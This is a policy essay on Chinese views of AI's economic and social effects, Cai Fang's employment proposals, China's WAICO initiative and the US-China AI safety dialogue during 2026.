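In his 2026 speech at Tsinghua, Xue made the wider argument that technology and society shape each other. He was disputing technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt to it. Applied to AI, this view holds that better models lead to growth more or less automatically. Several years ago, AI systems could reportedly already read some medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still have to settle who is responsible when a patient's life is at stake. California regulators told Xue that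 self-driving lorries were technically ready for long-haul routes, but that they expected slow adoption because drivers' unions were strongly opposed.

His main example is the car, whose history he divides into three phases. For a decade or two after Karl Benz's prototype, cars were toys for the rich, and most people still travelled by horse-drawn carriage. Between about 1910 and 1945 cars became a system. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, and governments built roads. Longer journeys created demand for petrol stations, and buyers who couldn't pay cash needed loans and insurance. Accidents made driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws necessary. Each addition made cars more useful, which brought in more drivers. In the third phase, after the Second World War, cars reorganised society itself, as American families moved to the suburbs and oil became central to world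 politics. (Xue dates the Model T to 1913, but Ford launched it in 1908 and introduced the moving assembly line in 1913.)

Xue compares today's language models to early car engines, with chips, data centres, networks and electricity as the roads. Xue says AI also needs the equivalent of traffic law: rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails, along with auditing and certification. A company that simply adds AI to its existing workflow will gain little, in Xue's view, so it has to redesign the work and divide tasks between people and machines, leaving the final decision to people. The public also has to trust the technology and know how to use it.

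The analogy helps identify what has to be built, but it is a poor guide to timing. Cars needed new roads before they could go far, whereas a chatbot reaches people through existing phones and networks. Xue acknowledges the faster pace, telling People's Daily that societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a technology, and that a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami".

### Has AI changed so little?

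Xue says that outside selected sectors there has been "much anticipation but little tangible progress", and that successful large-scale adoption is still the exception. He refers to analyses by consulting firms without naming any.

This is out of date as a description of adoption. By the end of 2025, more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI, according to the official figure in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), aims for over 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

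There is also some evidence of economic gains. The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements on six continents for its 2026 jobs barometer and found that productivity had grown much faster since 2022 in companies more exposed to AI. It also found that the companies with the largest gains had raised pay and hired more people. These findings are correlations, and exposed companies may be growing faster for other reasons.

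A narrower version of Xue's claim still holds. The manufacturing figure counts companies that use AI, however little, and doesn't show that they have reorganised around it or earned anything from it. Li and Wang (2026), two Peking University economists, find in their review *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等* ("How advances in AI affect inequality") that AI's effect on inequality depends partly on whether companies really adopt it, how they reorganise and what institutions surround them. Li and Wang also call for better measures of actual adoption, which neither Xue nor his critics have.

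### Why Chinese people are optimistic

Xue considers Chinese optimism about AI an advantage and attributes it to history. He told People's Daily that Europeans and Americans experienced the earlier industrial revolutions firsthand, and that the pain of adjusting remains in their collective memory. Those technologies were already mature when they reached China.

Sheehan has a different explanation for why Chinese officials used to worry so little about jobs, and he suspects many ordinary people felt the same way. China has had constant disruption since the 1980s, but income per person rose about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, so people learned to expect upheaval to make them better off. This seems more convincing than an explanation based on the memory of nineteenth-century Europe, because most Chinese adults lived through the changes in China. Sheehan's explanation also implies that the optimism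 could fade if incomes stop rising, whereas Xue's gives no reason to expect a change.

There are signs that public acceptance is fading, at least about work. Sheehan asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy people to rank seven risks. Jobs came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. The sample is tiny, as he says, but several insiders separately told him about the same turning point. In 2024 Baidu's robotaxis spread in Wuhan, and a local taxi company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The complaint went viral and led officials to take the fear of job losses seriously. Wuhan's taxi drivers were in a similar position to the Californian lorry drivers in Xue's speech, so public acceptance in China may be less secure than Xue suggests.

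### Two audiences

Xue assesses Chinese regulation differently for different audiences. He told the Sanders panel that it "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". Three months later, he told People's Daily that no other country is as proactive in guiding AI, and that China quickly introduces laws and regulations when a problem emerges.

The two statements can both be true, since a proactive government can still write flawed rules. But the second is hard to defend when China has been promising a comprehensive law since 2023. The East is Read's *Cai Fang* (2026), the translated introduction to Cai's book on AI and jobs, cites an International Monetary Fund index that doesn't support Xue either. It ranks China 31st for AI preparedness overall and 41st for regulation and ethics. The index measures readiness, not speed, so it doesn't refute Xue outright.

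The venue probably explains much of the difference. A Chinese scholar who admits faults sounds more credible to a wary American audience, while the Party's newspaper is an awkward place to list them, especially when the interviewer keeps inviting praise. Still, Xue named no specific weakness in Washington, and he told People's Daily that governance tends to lag behind technology and may fail to keep up. His diagnosis hardly changes between the two venues, so it is safer to rely on than his comparison of China with other countries.

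### Whom AI displaces first

Cai Fang is less confident that society will adapt by itself. In his June 2026 article in Study Times, which Party and government officials read, Cai writes that language models already match the average person in many white-collar tasks. He says the models are displacing people with weaker skills, particularly young people with only entry-level skills and older workers who struggle with digital tools. He expects job losses to spread to experts as models improve, and to manual workers as companies combine AI with robots.

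Cai says AI could in theory create as many jobs as it destroys, or more. But a company that replaces a clerk saves the wage at once. If it instead develops a tool to help less skilled people do better work, it may create jobs, but much of the benefit comes later and goes to society as a whole. Without intervention, companies will therefore invest too much in replacing workers. Cai wants the government to reward inventions that create jobs by paying out some of their long-term social return in advance. He doesn't say how officials would identify these inventions or what the subsidy would cost.

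PwC's finding that the most productive companies are also hiring counts against this argument but doesn't refute it. Those companies may be taking business from competitors that then cut staff, and new jobs don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Xinhua quotes the recruitment platform Maimai as saying that its new AI-related postings rose by 789% in a year, but those jobs are unlikely to help a displaced clerk.

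### Aligning AI with employment

Cai calls his remedy "alignment". In AI safety, the word means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Cai applies it to a social goal, which is to use laws, incentives and penalties to steer AI towards an "employment-friendly model of development", in which it augments workers more than it replaces them. His example is augmented reality combined with robots, which could make up for gaps in a worker's skills or strength. In the book introduction he goes further and wants employment-first principles built into the design of algorithms and the choice of data.

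A model that does exactly what its user wants is aligned in the technical sense, but it fails Cai's test if the user is an employer who wants to close a call centre. A tool that creates thousands of jobs could pass that test and still be unsafe. Making the algorithm account for employment looks difficult, because the same model can assist a clerk in one office and replace a clerk in another, and the employer decides which. Cai's incentives and penalties are more promising because they apply to the employer, although Sheehan doubts that anything short of heavy-handed intervention would outweigh the profit motive.

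### Training and income

Cai wants training to become a lifelong public service, funded mainly by the government. He thinks courses should last longer and teach what people still do better than AI, as well as how to operate it. He also opposes arbitrary limits on how often people can retrain.

His case for wider benefits starts from uncertainty. It is getting harder to say which subject a student should choose or which skills will protect a job, and therefore harder to decide in advance who deserves help. He proposes gradually lowering the conditions for benefits, and takes universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a reference for reforming what China already has:

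- The minimum living allowance would cover more people and pay more.
- The minimum wage would move towards a living wage, one that covers a worker's basic needs.
- The basic pension for urban and rural residents would go to all older people equally and unconditionally, without requiring contributions.

The same uncertainty weakens his case for training, because the government can't know what to teach if nobody knows which skills will last. Cai partly concedes this in his book introduction, where he describes a second phase in which AI matches or surpasses people and traditional skills no longer protect anyone. Pensions and allowances would still work in that phase, so they are a stronger part of his programme than training. The living wage makes workers more expensive, which increases the incentive to replace them. Cai doesn't discuss this problem or how the government would pay for the programme.

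Cai had already expressed these views in a 2024 article, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment*, which CSIS translated. It called for a "Chinese-style welfare state" and described AI as a "terminator" that could replace almost every profession. The Study Times article also supports universal benefits but uses neither phrase. Cai may have chosen milder words for a Party readership because Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism" that breeds idleness, but the newspaper's editors may also have softened the wording.

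### How far policy has moved

Policy has moved towards Cai's position on training and on steering AI. In October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the guidelines call for AI to go first to sectors that are dangerous or short of workers, and for officials to watch the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries. They encourage companies that introduce AI on a large scale to warn affected staff and help them into new roles. They also provide for retraining and a way to assess the risk to jobs.

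It is harder to say whether Cai influenced them. Xinhua's official summary, *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026), has his phrase about employment-friendly development in its title. But *聚焦稳就业保权益 一揽子民生政策将出* (2026), from Huanqiu, reports that the labour ministry had already used the phrase in January, along with a promise of lifelong training. The cabinet's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, which Huang covers in *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, came out two days before Cai's article. Cai may well have helped to shape official thinking earlier, or he may have been explaining a policy already in preparation.

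Labour arbitrators have also made replacing workers more expensive. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised, an arbitrator ruled that a company can't dismiss someone merely because AI can now do the job. Adopting AI is the company's choice, so it doesn't count as an unforeseeable change that would justify ending the contract. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see such rulings as a way to gain time by slowing the transition.

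The government has done much less on income. The October guidelines promise better social security for people in flexible work and some reform of income distribution, but the published summaries mention neither a living wage nor an unconditional pension. Either would commit the state to lasting payments of the kind Xi has criticised.

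## International governance and rivalry with the United States

Xi Jinping set out China's position on international AI governance in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a list of principles with no budget or timetable. In it, China argues that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China opposes exclusive blocs that hold back other countries' AI, and technological monopolies and unilateral coercion that disrupt supply chains. It also argues that people should always keep control of AI and that developers should test systems according to their risk. It supports UN discussions on an international body to govern AI, and wants developing countries to have more say.

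Only some of this is about safety. Human control and testing would restrict what developers do, whereas equal rights and the opposition to blocs concern who gets the technology. A government could endorse the parts about access without accepting any limit on its own companies. The words about coercion suited China's interests at the time, because the United States had begun restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips a year earlier.

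### From principles to WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xi raised it at that autumn's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, but AI Safety in China found its timeline, leadership and structure still unclear. Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, lists Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan among the founders and mentions no Western member. Most of the founders belong to the Global South (roughly, developing countries). At the World AI Conference that month, China also announced three measures to help such countries gain access to AI.

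The 2023 initiative raised the idea of a new body within the UN, but WAICO is a separate organisation. In the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue Lan calls it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN. He says the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy, so a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. But he says ideas must still be turned into action, which he sees as WAICO's job.

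By that reasoning, a group of 29 has much less legitimacy, and the United States has little reason to fear its disapproval. Xue had also told the Sanders panel in April that international efforts were "fragmented", citing the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the UN's scientific panel and many regional and bilateral schemes. He doesn't explain how WAICO would avoid adding to the fragmentation.

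His case is stronger on access. He thinks perhaps only China and the United States can now afford to develop the largest models, but any country can use them and invent applications. His interviewer cited an Ethiopian delegate who said Chinese AI supports Amharic, which by the interviewer's count has more than 100 million users. Chinese companies would also gain, because they could install systems and build infrastructure abroad on market terms and bring home ideas developed in other countries.

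Xue's openness about profit makes the offer more credible, since China is more likely to keep helping if its companies benefit. But these benefits have little to do with loss of control, his main worry. Spreading capable models widely could also make misuse harder to prevent, which he doesn't discuss.

### A parallel order

Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) conclude in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. Xue would partly agree. He denies that WAICO competes with the UN, but says that there is little reason to expect more from the United States at present and that this makes China's leadership "all the more important".

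The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which Trump formed in 2025 to make its members less reliant on China for AI supply chains. More than two dozen countries and the European Union have joined, according to a CNN report quoted by Slashdot. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that some American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. If a parallel order means a club that one power leads and builds around its own interests, both groups fit. That weakens the complaint more when it comes from the US government than when it comes from someone who wants a single set of rules under the UN.

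Yaqiu Wang criticizes China's approach for putting the state ahead of individual rights, which is a concern whether or not other countries form exclusive groups. The text of the initiative partly supports this criticism. It calls for equal rights for countries rather than people, and its stress on sovereignty leaves each government free to decide what its citizens may read or say. It also calls for protecting individuals' privacy and avoiding discrimination, but it doesn't mention free expression. Many Chinese models are free to download and modify, so users can in principle remove the political controls that Wang objects to, but most people will probably use the models unmodified.

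### Xue's safe zones

At the Sanders panel, Xue said governments had achieved so little because of uncertainty about the risks, technology that moves faster than governance, and geopolitics. His proposals dealt with geopolitics. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he began by rejecting the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China are in an AI race. He said that disruptive innovation could overturn the present order, and that the real race is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

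He then suggests that the two countries look for "safe zones", areas where they share an interest despite their rivalry. Safety is his main example, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Scientists from both countries and elsewhere could develop standards, technology and protocols together. He also wants the two governments to help poorer countries build capacity, so that a few countries and companies don't end up with all the powerful tools.

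The claim about the race is the least convincing part. Xue told People's Daily three months later that perhaps only two countries have the resources to work at the frontier. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. But the safe zones don't depend on denying the race, because two rivals can both want to avoid an accident, much as nuclear rivals do.

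A harder problem is that safety work can also help a competitor. A method for testing whether a model can design a pathogen reveals something about how to build such a model, and better ways of controlling AI agents make the agents more commercially valuable. Xue doesn't say how scientists would decide what is safe to share.

### Xiao Qian on distillation

Xiao Qian, his colleague at Tsinghua, is more worried that governments will use security as an excuse for exclusion. She published her commentary in The East is Read on 23 April 2026, during a dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accused Chinese developers of copying their models this way. On 24 April, the US State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

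Xiao argues that distillation is a common technique that makes smaller models cheaper, that its legal status is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. She says American officials and companies have turned a technical and commercial dispute into one about national security by warning that distilled models could help with cyberattacks, disinformation or military work. In her view, this allows OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to shut out competitors in the name of security. Developing countries suffer most, because they must either accept the rules of a few foreign companies or spend years building their own systems. She fears that the world will split into competing blocs, with higher costs and slower innovation.

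Xiao doesn't try to settle whether the accusations are true, which matters less to her argument than it would to a court. But a common technique can still spread dangerous abilities. If a company builds safeguards into its model and a competitor copies the abilities without the safeguards, the security concern is real even if the company also wants to protect its profits. Xiao would need to show that the danger is small or that the barriers don't reduce it.

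So far the barriers don't seem to have kept Chinese AI from spreading. CNN reports that limited access to chips and smaller capital markets pushed Chinese developers towards open models. Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from under 15% to over 54% in the year to September 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, and the share might have risen without the restrictions. Still, the increase suggests that developing countries have more choice than Xiao feared, and it fits her other prediction, that outside pressure would strengthen China's industry.

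### The American objections

The Sanders panel provoked some of the US opposition to Xue's ideas. Pekingnology quotes Fox News saying that Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Both guests are academics, although Xue chairs a national expert committee. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hope for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

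In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects China not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends keeping talks narrow while applying as much pressure as possible through export controls. He thinks only this combination can change the Chinese leadership's calculations and make AI safe in the long run.

There are good reasons to take this view seriously. Neither government can easily check how the other's companies train or test their models, so either could break a promise to be careful with little risk of being caught. An agreement that slows both countries also helps the one that is behind. A country with a comfortable lead can delay a risky model, but one in a close race may feel it can't. On this view, the American lead is itself a safety measure, and separating safety from rivalry would give up the main source of leverage.

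But this argument depends on the United States keeping its lead. Xiao cites a Stanford report that found the gap between American and Chinese models was narrowing. If the controls fail to keep China well behind, the United States will have no time to spare and will need an agreement more. Bessent thinks the controls are working, at least for hardware, and says China is probably "many years behind" in chips.

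China has sometimes linked the two subjects too. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who worked on the issue under President Biden recalls that China was initially unreceptive to AI talks, partly because it was unhappy with export controls. It changed its mind after realising that the world expected both powers to lead and that talking had little downside. This supports McGuire's suspicion that China may want the appearance of cooperation, though a government can join talks for its reputation and still find them useful.

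### What happened in Geneva

Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and didn't meet again for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they recommend that both countries send senior officials and technical experts to new talks. They want these talks to cover cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Their proposed agenda is close to Xue's safe zones, though they were writing for an American think tank.

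The Geneva talks had some success. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with an agreement later in 2024 on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. American politics also contributed to the long pause in talks that followed. According to ChinaTalk's speaker, the Trump administration dismissed AI safety entirely when it took office. The experience shows that such talks are fragile, but it isn't good evidence that China makes them pointless.

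### The dialogue since May 2026

At their meeting in Beijing in mid-May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. Bessent, who had attacked the Sanders panel about two weeks before, called the planned talks on AI protocols one of the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and could begin within four to eight weeks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, but the ministry gave no agenda.

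The talks took four months to begin. In her September article, Xiao blames both governments for the poor conditions. The United States wanted to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Bessent had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation. China called for technical discussions but hadn't publicly said what it wanted from them, so the Americans shaped most of the agenda. The article is more even-handed than her April commentary, which criticized only the United States.

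Her best argument for talking is that it could keep an accident from escalating. If an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's network, the victim may take it for an attack and retaliate. Each side therefore wants a quick way to explain an accident, even if it trusts the other very little. She proposes starting with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. A government could also call a deliberate attack an accident, but a warning with technical details would be easier to check than a general promise of good conduct.

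Pekingnology's introduction to the Xue interview had reported plans for dedicated AI safety talks in mid-September. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reports that American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on Sunday 20 September. But China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the discussion within consultations on trade. AI safety was thus one item in a wider negotiation, which does not suit those who hope to keep it separate from economic rivalry.

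The presidents met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold the next meeting of the dialogue by November, under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the new working groups even though there was no major breakthrough. CNN was more critical, saying the summit had produced little substance on AI beyond ideas the two sides had already discussed. At the summit, Xi asked that the two countries "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which CNN read as a complaint about American restrictions.

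Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go further than a hotline, because it would deal with models before anything has gone wrong. The channel itself will mean little until one side uses it to report something embarrassing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

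The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for lasting human control, and that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules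 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which leaves little room for the UN role that China and Xue want.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue. The leaders discussed AI risks anyway, which supports McGuire's view that the United States can combine talks with pressure, and Xue's view that the two countries can find common ground without ending their rivalry. Neither Xue nor McGuire can yet point to a change in how either country develops or tests its models.

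It isn't clear whether the dialogue has met since September, because no report found by early December confirms that the November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.
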